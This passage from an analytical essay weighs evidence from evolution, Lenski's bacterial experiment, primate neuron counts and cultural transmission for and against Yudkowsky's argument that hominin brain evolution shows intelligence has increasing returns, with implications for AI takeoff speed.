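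Yudkowsky recognizes this possibility in the case of sexual selection. If everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer, a very small cognitive gain can bring a large gain in offspring. An AI working out how proteins fold gets no such disproportionate benefit from being slightly better, so he says we should expect less of the advantage to carry over to machines. He still thinks it would take a "baroque interpretation" of the record to find diminishing returns.

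A simpler interpretation may be enough, because his own account of hominin evolution has the same effect as sexual selection. If competition among hominins came to depend more on brains, each point of ability would have led to more additional offspring than before, so mutations that added fewer points could still have spread. Stronger selection on brains would explain the apparent acceleration, but it would also lower the minimum amount of ability each mutation had to add. How far that minimum fell depends on how much the gain in offspring per point increased, which nobody has measured.

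### Improvements that become rarer

Useful mutations could also become rarer, even if each one helped as much as before. The statistician R. A. Fisher described a reason for this in 1930 with a geometric model. It treats an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and the best combination of traits as another point. A mutation moves the organism some distance in a random direction, and it helps only if the organism ends up closer to the best point. Almost half of all mutations help when the organism is far from the best point, but when it is near, most overshoot or go off to the side. With 25 traits and moves of length 1, about 40 percent of mutations help at a distance of 10, 16 percent at a distance of 2.5, and about half a percent at a distance of 1.

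In Fisher's model, the largest possible gain also shrinks near the best point. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, tried to separate the two effects in a virus that infects bacteria. They compared parents with randomly chosen offspring in three high-fitness and three low-fitness populations. They estimated that 16 percent of mutations were helpful in the low-fitness populations and none in the high-fitness ones, while the average size of a mutation's effect did not differ significantly. They assumed that helpful and harmful effects follow the same distribution, so they could have missed a change in only the helpful ones.

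The rarity of beneficial mutations slows evolution, though it does not violate the lower bound on s. Suppose that copying errors change a given letter of DNA once in 100 million copies, the rate in Yudkowsky's essay. In a population of 500,000, counting one copy per individual as he does, a particular one-letter mutation appears about every 200 generations. If it has a 6 percent chance of spreading each time it appears, the average wait for one that will spread is about 3,300 generations, much longer than the 875 it then needs to fix. If several different mutations would do the same job, the wait is shorter.

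| Mutations that would do the job | Average wait (generations) | Wait plus time to fix | Steps in five million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 908 | about 220 |
| 10 | 333 | 1,208 | about 166 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 4,208 | about 48 |

The advantage is 3 percent in every row, yet evolution becomes more than four times slower. A slowdown like this should appear in the fossil record unless something offset it. A larger population could have done so, since more births produce more mutations.

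### Many small changes at once

The fixation formulas describe how one new mutation spreads from a single carrier to the whole population. But traits such as brain size can depend on many gene variants that are already common. Suppose 1,000 places in the genome each have a variant that adds 1 ml to the brain per copy, and half of all copies at each place in the population are that variant. People have two copies of each place, so the variants add 1,000 ml on average. If selection raises the share to 55 percent at every place, the average brain grows by 100 ml without any variant becoming universal.

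An advantage of 0.01 percent for each variant would be enough to do this in about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. A new mutation with the same advantage would have only a 0.02 percent chance of becoming fixed, which would take over six million years. Selection can therefore use far smaller advantages than those in Yudkowsky's argument if the variants are already common and can act independently.

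This probably could not have continued for the whole of hominin evolution, because once a variant is universal, selection cannot make it more common, and further growth requires new mutations. The limit on serial steps is a strong objection if greater intelligence requires a long series of improvements that build on one another, but a much weaker one if intelligence comes mostly from thousands of small changes that work separately.

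### Diminishing returns in a flask

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment lets researchers directly compare the fitness of bacteria with that of their ancestors, which is impossible for modern humans and australopiths. The experiment follows twelve populations of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, in flasks with a small amount of sugar. Every day the researchers move one percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it regrows through about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. To measure fitness, they mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain and compare how fast the two grow. A fitness of 1.2 relative to the ancestor means growing 20 percent faster than the ancestor.

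In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment*, give both equations, in which w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

Hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

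Both curves flatten over time, but the hyperbolic curve can never rise above a fitness of about 1.70, whereas the power law has no ceiling. Lenski and colleagues tested the two predictions with more than 1,100 new competitions, using nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1 percent, and all nine populations were still improving. The power law had predicted a rise of 3.9 percent and the hyperbolic curve 1.3 percent.

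The power law gives a good picture of what diminishing returns look like:

| Fitness relative to the ancestor | Generations needed in total | Generations since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1.4 | 6,500 | 5,400 |
| 1.6 | 27,100 | 20,600 |
| 1.8 | 94,300 | 67,100 |

Each equal gain takes three to five times as long as the one before. The last row is still a prediction; most of the populations have reached generation 80,000, according to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* describes a similar slowdown in yeast.

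The shape of the fitness curve does not show why the bacteria's improvement slowed. *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (Baake, González Casanova and colleagues, 2018) develops the 2013 paper's explanation that a helpful mutation adds less to bacteria that are already fitter. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that the slowing curve alone can hardly distinguish between competing models, including some in which mutations do not affect one another. A few hundred skulls are unlikely to settle the question for hominins when 50,000 generations of exact measurements cannot settle it for bacteria.

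In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues disrupted genes throughout the bacterial genome and measured the effects. In one population, 6.8 percent of these disruptions helped the ancestor, 4.3 percent helped its descendants after 2,000 generations, and 3.2 percent helped them after 15,000. The helpful mutations also changed. Only 5.9 percent of those that helped the ancestor still helped after 2,000 generations, while others that had been useless or harmful became helpful. Couce and colleagues think this turnover helps to explain why the bacteria keep improving.

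The experiment supports Yudkowsky in one respect. If hominin intelligence had followed a curve like this one, and his fossil stages were roughly equal gains, the stage after a two-million-year one would have lasted six to ten million years, which did not happen.

But the bacteria live in the same conditions every day, while hominins spread into new habitats, took up new tools and had to deal with other hominins who were changing too. Lenski and colleagues note that biologists usually expect adaptation to continue for so long only when the environment changes, because a change brings new ways to improve. The steady pace of hominin evolution could mean that intelligence stayed about as easy to improve, or that new uses for intelligence kept appearing and made up for falling returns on the old ones.

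Something similar happened in one of the twelve flasks. The growth medium contains citrate, which the ancestral bacteria could not eat, and the population in that flask evolved the ability to live on it. A hominin who learned to dig up roots or hunt large animals would also have gained a second food, no matter how hard it had become to get better at picking fruit.

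## The view that a human brain is a primate brain made larger

Yudkowsky's argument from brain size works only if neural software improved a great deal between australopiths and humans. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who counts brain cells, has the best evidence for a simpler explanation. She argues that a human brain has roughly as many neurons as any primate brain of its size would, and that this large number might be enough to explain what people can do. Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, uses her counts to argue that much of the human advantage came from putting more resources into a design that other primates already had.

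### Counting neurons in a liquid

Neuroscientists widely believed that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons, according to *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009). Most of the senior researchers Herculano-Houzel informally surveyed thought the number of cells was already established, but none could name an original source. Counting is hard because neurons are much more densely packed in some parts of the brain than in others, so extrapolating from a few thin slices to the whole brain can give a very inaccurate total.

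Her method gets rid of the unevenness by more or less turning preserved brain tissue into soup, as she explains in MIRI's *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview by the institute that published Yudkowsky's report. *All brains are made of this* describes the procedure. A researcher breaks up the tissue in salt water and detergent, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. Once the nuclei have spread evenly through a known volume of liquid, a small sample represents the whole brain. A stain that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, shows which nuclei came from neurons. If a millionth of the liquid contains 170,000 nuclei and half of them take up the stain, the brain had about 85 billion neurons.

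### Three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee

Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that the relation between a brain's mass, M, and its number of neurons, N, differs between groups of mammals:

Rodents: M is proportional to N^1.550

Primates: M is proportional to N^1.056

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is only about 11 times as heavy. The capuchin monkey therefore has 3.7 billion neurons in a brain of 52 grams, while the capybara, a rodent, has 1.6 billion in a brain of 75 grams.

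The table compares the two rules' predictions for a 1.5-kilogram brain with the counts that Azevedo and colleagues (2009), including Herculano-Houzel, made in the brains of four men.

| | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Other cells in the whole brain | 46 billion | 112 billion | 85 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
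| Neurons in the cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The human brain's total number of neurons is within a tenth of the primate prediction and seven times the rodent prediction. The fit is worse in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in much of our thinking, which has over a third fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectations. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the human cortex, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. The exact shortfall is therefore uncertain, but all three averages are below the predicted 25 billion, so an unusually crowded cortex does not explain human intelligence.

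In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel uses the primate rule to predict 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee brain and 33 billion for the gorilla brain. By this estimate, humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. She also predicts 27 to 35 billion for australopiths and their close relatives, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. The hominin figures were calculated from skull volumes by assuming the rule, so they aren't independent evidence that hominin brains followed it.

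Counting neurons also helps explain why elephants, whose brains are far larger than ours, are not cleverer than we are. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but that 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of special demands of sensing and movement. The human cortex has about three times as many neurons as the elephant's. The size view therefore has to be a claim about neurons in particular parts of the brain, above all the cortex, which is how Herculano-Houzel (2016) puts it in *The human advantage*.

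Herculano-Houzel links neurons to ability by comparing species. Capuchins have much larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, yet gorillas outperform them, which counts against the older view that brain size relative to the body explains human intelligence. She cites a 2007 analysis by Deaner and colleagues, who found that absolute brain size was the best predictor of cognitive ability among non-human primates. If ability rises with brain size across the other primates, then size probably explains some of the human lead, since humans have the largest primate brain. But the comparison can't show how much, because none of the other species comes close to human ability.

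### Nine human brains

Everything known about the total number of neurons in a human brain comes from very few people. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, could find only two studies. The four men in the first had an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. For a sample of four, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

3.182 × 8.1 / √4 ≈ 13 billion

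so the average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The second study covered five women between the ages of 71 and 84, and their average was only 67 billion, with a range for the true average of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The women's brains were lighter, but even among these five, more brain did not mean more neurons. The heaviest brain weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion neurons, and the lightest weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion.

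Goriely worries that researchers have built scaling laws on such numbers, and that the figures for other species have the same problem. I think the main result still holds approximately. For the women's average brain weight of 1,291 grams, the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule about 11 billion. A count of 67 billion is a sixth below the primate prediction and six times the rodent one. Human brains clearly resemble those of other primates in the number of neurons they have for their weight, but "just the number expected" is too precise.

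### Shulman's brute-force story

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman said a "brute force story" can explain much of what makes humans different. People have larger brains than chimpanzees and a longer childhood in which to learn. He compared this to making an AI model bigger and training it for longer.

If human intelligence took only a larger brain, other animals should have evolved it too. Shulman answers that most of them die too soon. Suppose a small mammal has a 50 percent chance of dying every three months. Only about one in a thousand survives 30 months, so a long childhood would be wasted on nearly all of them. Large, long-lived animals that have hands and something to learn from one another benefit more from a big brain.

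In a written discussion of the same evidence with Yudkowsky, Shulman pointed out that primates' special feature looks like an improvement in hardware, since they fit more neurons into each gram of brain. Signals also travel shorter distances in a compact brain, so it can combine its results faster than an elephant's or a whale's. But chimpanzees share this advantage, so while it helps to explain why a primate became the cleverest animal, it doesn't explain why that primate was a human.

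Shulman attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to humans' larger brains, longer childhoods and some changes in motivation. Humans play more, even as adults, and are keener to copy one another. These changes in motivation alter what the brain does, so they count as neural software by the definition used here, though they could be quite simple. Shulman told Yudkowsky that he leaned towards this explanation but that nobody had conclusively shown it.

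### Sutskever's steeper line

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has drawn a different lesson from brain size. In a talk at NeurIPS (Sutskever, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever full talk at NeurIPS 2024 Vancouver 15122024*), he looked back on ten years of AI research and predicted that "pre-training as we know it will end". In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous collection of text, and for years companies had improved their models mainly by doing more of it.

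According to *an observation on self play*, a LessWrong post about the talk, Sutskever showed a chart of brain mass against body mass in different animals. Most mammals fall along a straight line, but the hominins fall along a steeper one. Sutskever took this as a sign that nature has more than one scaling law, and that AI researchers have so far found only the first.

This seems to contradict Herculano-Houzel, who says that humans follow the same rule as other primates. But her rule relates neurons to brain mass, and his chart relates brain mass to body mass. Humans can follow one and break the other. On charts like his, where each step along an axis multiplies the mass, the slope is the exponent b in

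brain mass = k × (body mass)^b

Suppose that over some period hominin bodies became 50 percent heavier while their brains tripled in weight. Then the slope b is ln 3 / ln 1.5, or about 2.7, far higher than for mammals in general. Any lineage whose brain grows much faster than its body will have a steep slope, whether the cause is better wiring, better food or chance, so we can't tell from the slope whether each gram of brain became more useful.

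Herculano-Houzel also doubts that the human brain is unusually large for the human body. When she left the great apes out of the comparison, the human brain was within 10 percent of the size expected for a primate of human weight. She suggests that gorillas and orangutans are the exceptions, because their bodies grew far larger than expected for their brains. This weakens the idea that hominin brains followed a new scaling law, but those brains still tripled in size, and Shulman's account depends on that growth.

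### What a neuron count leaves out

Yudkowsky could accept all these counts and still say that most of the difference from chimpanzees is in the software. Two computers with the same number of transistors can run very different programs. Herculano-Houzel also allows that arrangement matters. She mentions possible changes in the relative size of areas of the cortex, in the wiring beneath the front of the brain, and in parts of the cerebellum, and expects them to work together with the larger number of neurons.

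An experiment on guppies gives some support to Yudkowsky's point that organs can change size quickly under selection. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, compared guppies from lines bred for larger or smaller brains. The lines differed by more than 15 percent in brain mass relative to the body, with matching differences in the number of neurons. So selection for brain size alone can produce more neurons. But laboratory guppies, unlike hominins, do not have to find the extra food a larger brain needs.

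The evidence on reorganization is mixed. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports a study by Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and others, who found that the share of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain involved in planning, did not expand in human evolution. This counts against the popular idea that humans have an unusually large prefrontal cortex, which would be one simple kind of reorganization. But a region can keep its share of neurons and still connect them differently.

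Wiring changes with brain size. In primates, the number of cortical neurons with long-distance fibres rises only as N^0.841, where N is the number of neurons in the cortex. If N triples, the number with such fibres increases about 2.5 times, so a larger share of neurons have only local connections. Herculano-Houzel reports that the volume of the human brain's long-distance wiring fits the pattern in other primates. Some of the difference in wiring between humans and apes may therefore be a side effect of size. However, this pattern concerns only the amount of wiring, and two brains with the same amount could still differ in which neurons connect to which.

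Changes in the timing of development make the distinction even less clear. Herculano-Houzel cites the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who argued that the human brain keeps growing as though it belonged to a larger body. Such a change could add billions of neurons without a new brain design. It could also alter the software, because a brain that takes longer to mature has more time to adjust its connections as it learns.

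Genes could in principle help to separate the two answers. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that brains grew larger in monkeys, apes and humans because their genomes gained copies of a DNA sequence called DUF1220. More copies would have led to more neurons, and so to larger brains and greater ability. If this is right, it supports the explanation based on size, because repeating an existing sequence is a much simpler change than assembling new circuits. But a gene that adds neurons could have other effects too, so finding one would not show how much of the human advantage came from the extra neurons.

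### Larger brains among living people

People with larger brains are slightly cleverer on average, as one might expect if intelligence depended mainly on brain size, but the relation is weak. Shulman cites large brain-scan studies that found a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and measured ability, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. He puts it at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for errors in the tests. At a correlation of 0.3, differences in brain size are associated with only 9 percent of the variation in scores (0.3 squared). Shulman also cites a genetic correlation of 0.24, which suggests that the genetic influences on size and on ability overlap only a little.

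Even this weak link between brain size and test scores may not be causal. Besides childhood nutrition, Yudkowsky names parasite resistance as something that could affect both. Comparing siblings removes some of these differences, because siblings usually grow up in the same home. Herculano-Houzel cites a 2000 study that found no significant correlation within families, although a small study can easily miss a weak correlation.

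Naively extrapolating the correlation between brain size and IQ gives a gain of about 35 points for a tripled brain. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, and brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 percent. With a cautious correlation of 0.2, a brain 10 percent larger goes with 0.2 × 15 = 3 more points. Tripling a brain takes about 11.5 successive increases of 10 percent, because 1.1^11.5 is about 3, and 11.5 × 3 is about 35.

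The answer depends heavily on how one extrapolates. Tripling the brain takes 20 steps if each step adds 10 percent of the original size, instead of about eleven and a half if each adds 10 percent of the current size.

| Correlation | Points for a brain 10% larger | Tripled brain, compounding | Tripled brain, equal additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 35 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 52 | 90 |

Shulman did a similar calculation for a doubled brain. He treated the doubling as an increase of about eight standard deviations in brain size and, using a correlation of 0.25 between size and ability, estimated a gain of two standard deviations in ability, or 30 IQ points.

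Size could have contributed more than the 35 points. The five women's brains suggest that brain volume is a poor guide to how many neurons a person has, and Herculano-Houzel found no relation between the two in preliminary data on rats of the same age. If larger brains within a species often don't have more neurons, the correlation understates what extra neurons would do. Hominins also evolved longer childhoods along with larger brains, whereas a living person with a slightly larger brain has a childhood of ordinary length. Herculano-Houzel expects that adding neurons could bring accelerating gains, or a sudden gain at some threshold, because neurons work in combination. A straight line fitted to data from living people would miss both effects, though she offers no measurement of either.

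The true gain could be less than 35 points. If good nutrition explains most of the correlation, enlarging the brain by itself might add very little. The gains might also shrink well before the brain tripled in size. No living person has a brain three times the average size or a third of it, so the data cover neither end of the extrapolation.

IQ is also the wrong scale for comparing species, because it ranks people against other people. By the same calculation in reverse, a human with a brain a third of the normal size would score 65, but people who score 65 can talk, and chimpanzees cannot learn to talk as they do. Someone who favours the software explanation can therefore argue that the real gap is much larger than 35 points. Those who favour size can reply that the slope among living people was never a good measure of differences between species, and Herculano-Houzel warns against applying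 her rule for species to individuals.

Variation among people does show that intellectual ability can vary greatly without much change in brain size. Yudkowsky observes that von Neumann produced far more than twice the scientific output of an average person, apparently without needing a brain even twice the average size. This doesn't settle what separates humans from chimpanzees, because people may differ mostly in how many small harmful mutations they carry, as Shulman suggests, while species differ in the design those mutations damage.

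### Small brains in recent hominins

*Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* would be excellent tests of how much brain size matters to intelligence, but no one knows what they could do. The primate rule gives about 31 to 40 billion neurons for the *Homo naledi* skulls, no more than half the human number, and about 28 billion for *Homo floresiensis*, the same as for a chimpanzee. If either species thought much as we do, brain size cannot be the main explanation for human intelligence.

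*Homo naledi* had human-like folds in its frontal lobe, which hint at different wiring but reveal little about its behaviour. Researchers dispute whether it deliberately buried its dead. If it did, a brain of about 500 ml could support behaviour usually associated with much larger brains, which would favour an explanation based on software rather than size. If the bodies reached the caves in some other way, the folds would be the only evidence left for that explanation.

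If Kaifu and colleagues are right that *Homo floresiensis* descends from *Homo erectus*, its ancestors had brains about twice as large as its own, and the smaller brain may have kept some of their better wiring. Stone tools would not prove this, since hominins were already making them before brains began to grow. We would need evidence that the species could do something that *Homo erectus* could do and australopiths could not. So far, neither species refutes the size view.

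### What size or software would mean for further gains

If size explains most of the human lead, the same design could produce more intelligence with more neurons and more time for learning, though food and birth limit how far brains can do this. The size view does not settle how much ability this would add. Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. If both increases brought the same gain in ability, each further gain of that size would require tripling the neurons again, which is the pattern of diminishing returns in Yudkowsky's fizzle. If the step from gorilla to human brought a much larger gain, as she suspects it may have, returns were rising over that range.

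If software explains most of the lead, more neurons would help much less unless the wiring also improved. But a better procedure could bring a large gain in a brain, or a machine, of the same size. In the discussion with Shulman, the AI researcher Rohin Shah summarized Yudkowsky's position as the claim that humans have some general capacity for thought that chimpanzees lack. On that view, progress could look unimpressive until somebody found the missing piece. It would then matter whether any comparable pieces remain, but we cannot learn this from the human example because it contains only one such step. Yudkowsky expects plenty of room for improvement, partly because human thinking is clumsy in places. He points out that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

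## The view that culture and a change in what was selected explain the human lead

The size view and the software view both explain the human lead by features of the individual brain. But the people who landed on the Moon used metallurgy, algebra and radio that they had learned from others, and nobody could have worked all of that out in one lifetime. Humans also greatly outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky admits that this makes it hard to judge brains by human achievements. If large populations or writing account for more of our ability to build nuclear weapons, then larger brains and better neural software account for less of it.

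If culture explains most of the human lead over chimpanzees, we can infer little from that lead about what a still better brain would achieve. A second argument is that, for most of the past, selection hardly favored the abilities that put people on the Moon, so we can't use the lead to estimate how quickly those abilities would improve under steady selection.

### Intelligence outside the brain

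François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, made the case for culture in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He thinks human intelligence lies mostly in civilization, including its books, computers and mathematics, and that a brain is one part of this larger system. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had nothing to read and would probably have spoken only one language, with fewer than 5,000 words. Yudkowsky quotes and answers the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

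In his report, Yudkowsky attributes a related view to the economist Robin Hanson but notes that Hanson has not confirmed it. On this view, progress comes from billions of people building on one another's work, and one machine as clever as a person would add only a tiny fraction to that progress.

Recent history strongly supports part of this view. Farming, writing and spaceflight all appeared after the late Ice Age, while the average brain shrank, so larger brains cannot explain them. But this history is much better evidence about why people today differ from Ice Age people than about why Ice Age people differed from chimpanzees.

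Chollet also points to children who grew up without human company and could not later learn to speak. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky compares them with people who grow up without visual input. The visual part of their brain develops poorly, but that does not mean light contains the instructions for seeing. Evolution could produce a visual system that depends on light because light was always present, and children could likewise evolve to depend on the people who were always around them. These cases show that a child needs culture, but not how much of her intelligence comes from it. Chimpanzees that live among people are a better test. They cannot learn to talk as children do, so human brains must differ in some way that lets them absorb culture.

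Chollet also argues that if the brain were what held people back, people with extremely high IQs would gain extreme power or solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable, and they do not. Yudkowsky replies that people are too alike for this to show much. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for selection to favour any of the genes strongly. Complicated abilities must therefore be almost universal within a species, and even von Neumann had the same basic mental abilities as his neighbours. We also could not have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee that no human would ever build a rocket.

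Whether one mind can outdo a whole civilization is harder to test. Yudkowsky describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion, which weakens the evidence. Kasparov also relied on culture, since he had learned from generations of earlier players.

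AlphaGo Zero shows more clearly that a machine does not always need what a culture has learned. The program learned the board game Go from scratch by playing against itself, and within three days it played far better than any human, although people had been building up knowledge of the game for centuries. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games quickly, whereas experiments in a field like chemistry take time.

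### When copying becomes good enough

Chimpanzees also learn from one another, so anyone who holds the culture view has to explain why chimpanzee knowledge does not build up the way human knowledge does. One possible reason is that chimpanzees copy less accurately. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post about how suddenly AI might improve, cites work by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as copying improves. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, it takes an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts to reach the first failed copy. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles that average from 10 attempts to 20.

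A model invented for illustration shows how much can depend on this. Let K be the knowledge of one generation:

next K = (r + g)K + b

Here r is the share of knowledge that survives into the next generation, g is the amount of new knowledge people build on each unit they inherit, and b is what they work out without help. Knowledge levels off at b/(1 − r − g) if r + g is less than 1, and keeps growing if r + g is more than 1.

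| Share that survives (r) | New knowledge per unit inherited (g) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.06 | stops at about 2.3 times b |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | stops at 25 times b |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | eventually doubles about every 70 generations |
| 1.00 | 0.06 | eventually doubles about every 12 generations |

The species in the second and third rows could have nearly the same brain, even though one would never learn more than a few things and the other would eventually accumulate enough knowledge to reach the Moon. So the culture view can explain an enormous lead without an enormous difference between brains.

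The threshold may be less sharp in practice. In the LessWrong discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a commenter points out that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. A species might become able to pass on one skill after another, so its stock of knowledge would grow gradually.

### A billion lessons and one generation

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope uses cultural transmission to argue against a common prediction about AI. Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly outpace the training that produced it, as human abilities outpaced human evolution. Pope argues that human abilities jumped because culture let people pass on learning that had mostly been lost with each generation, and that AI developers have no reason to imitate that waste.

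An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it knows disappears when it dies. Only changes in genes reliably reach the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself at least twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion adjustments for every one that evolution makes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture still gains information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Once hominins could pass on much of what they learned, knowledge that would previously have been lost began to accumulate.

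This number depends on his assumption about what survives. If only one part in a billion survived, culture would have almost no advantage. He also treats each adjustment in a brain as worth at least as much as a generation of selection, which nobody has measured. The main point doesn't need such a precise number, though, because people have clearly changed their way of life since the Ice Age much faster than genes could have changed it.

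Pope says developers do not train millions of small models and then throw away what each has learned, so AI has no such waste to eliminate. He therefore thinks the human takeoff provides no evidence that AI will make a similar jump. He still considers fast progress possible, because AIs could do AI research or seek out their own training data, but he would judge that possibility from experiments on AI.

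He also writes that the brain evolved very little while culture carried people far beyond their ancestors. That is plausible for the last few tens of thousands of years. But over the last few million, culture and the brain changed together, and each may have driven the other.

### How culture could have enlarged the brain

The best-known example of culture changing genes concerns milk. Several populations that took up herding evolved the ability to digest milk in adulthood, because people who could digest it gained more from keeping animals. A review by Key covers the evidence that tools and other learned habits affected hominins in the same way. Sharp stones made meat easier to get and chew, a better diet supplied energy for a larger brain, and hominins with larger brains could learn more complicated ways of finding food. This builds on Aiello and Wheeler's hypothesis that hominins could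 support larger brains because better food let them manage with smaller guts.

Such a loop can produce a lot of growth from a small push. Take the logarithmic curve from the earlier model of brain size, and multiply the benefit by K, the value of the knowledge available to learn. The best size is then K/c instead of 1/c, so a population with twice as much worth learning should evolve brains twice as large. Now suppose that a 1 percent increase in everyone's brain size also raises K by about m percent, because larger-brained people discover and remember more. If an invention makes knowledge 10 percent more valuable, the best brain size rises by a factor of

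1.1^(1/(1 − m))

Brains grow by 21 percent when m is 0.5 and become 2.6 times as large when m is 0.9. If m reaches 1, they keep growing until something outside the model stops them.

On this curve, better software alone would not change the brain's size. Culture causes all the growth in this example, whereas Yudkowsky attributes the growth of hominin brains to improved wiring.

Some of the evidence in Key's review suggests that the parts of such a loop exist. Morgan and colleagues found that active teaching, especially with language, helped people learn to make stone tools, so hominins who depended on tools would have benefited from being better teachers and learners. Hecht and colleagues trained living people to make Acheulean tools, the hand-axes and cleavers that hominins began to make about 1.75 million years ago. The people who did best differed from the others in the wiring beneath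 one region at the front of the brain, and the training also changed the participants' brains. Selection could have acted on differences like these if they were partly genetic. But the experiments cannot show that tool-making produced human brains, because the people tested already had them.

Will and colleagues compared fossils from different habitats and found that later *Homo* had larger brains on steppe and grassland, where there was less plant growth. They think this is because these hominins hunted large cattle-like animals more often and in more complicated ways. This fits a feedback loop between hunting skill and brain size, though grassland hominins may have differed in many other ways.

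The dates are a problem for any account that relies on cumulative culture alone. According to Key, the earliest stone-tool evidence that hominins depended on it is about 600,000 years old. By that date, cumulative culture could have contributed to the second of Gingerich's two periods of brain growth, but not to the first, which ended about 1.5 million years ago. Simpler copying could have contributed earlier, since hominins were making stone tools about 3.3 million years ago. Cumulative culture may also be older than the evidence for it, because wooden tools and gestures usually leave no trace.

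Key repeatedly warns that nobody knows whether the habit or the body that suited it came first. He calls several of his proposed loops conjecture.

### What evolution rewarded

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that humans overtook chimpanzees very quickly but thinks the speed shows little about intelligence. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, he argues that selection on chimpanzees does not mainly favour making tools, doing science or accumulating culture. There could therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things but have not evolved because they bring a chimpanzee little benefit. Once a species begins to live in a way that rewards such changes, it can acquire them quickly, and the speed then reflects how long selection had not favoured them.

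Rohin Shah compares this to his own education in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He imagines studying physics for years and turning to abstract algebra only when he needs it for research. His practice with physics lets him learn algebra unusually fast. His ability in algebra would jump suddenly, but his ability in physics, the subject he had been working on, would not.

Christiano adds that human intelligence is extremely useful to groups, while selection acts mainly on individuals, who hardly benefit from passing on what they know. A standard rule from biology, Hamilton's rule, shows how much this can matter. A gene for helping spreads if

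relatedness × benefit to the one helped > cost to the helper

Suppose teaching a skill lowers the teacher's expected number of offspring by 1 percent and raises the pupil's by 5 percent. A gene for such teaching spreads only if the relatedness between teacher and pupil is above 0.2. Selection would favour teaching one's own child (0.5) but not a cousin (0.125), even though the group would gain five times what it lost. The result would be much less teaching than would be best for everyone.

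The same rule also leads to an objection. Chimpanzees have children too, so teaching could have started within their families. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that chimpanzees and other animals have evolved many kinds of altruism despite such obstacles. If a little culture would have helped them even more, it is odd that they did not evolve it.

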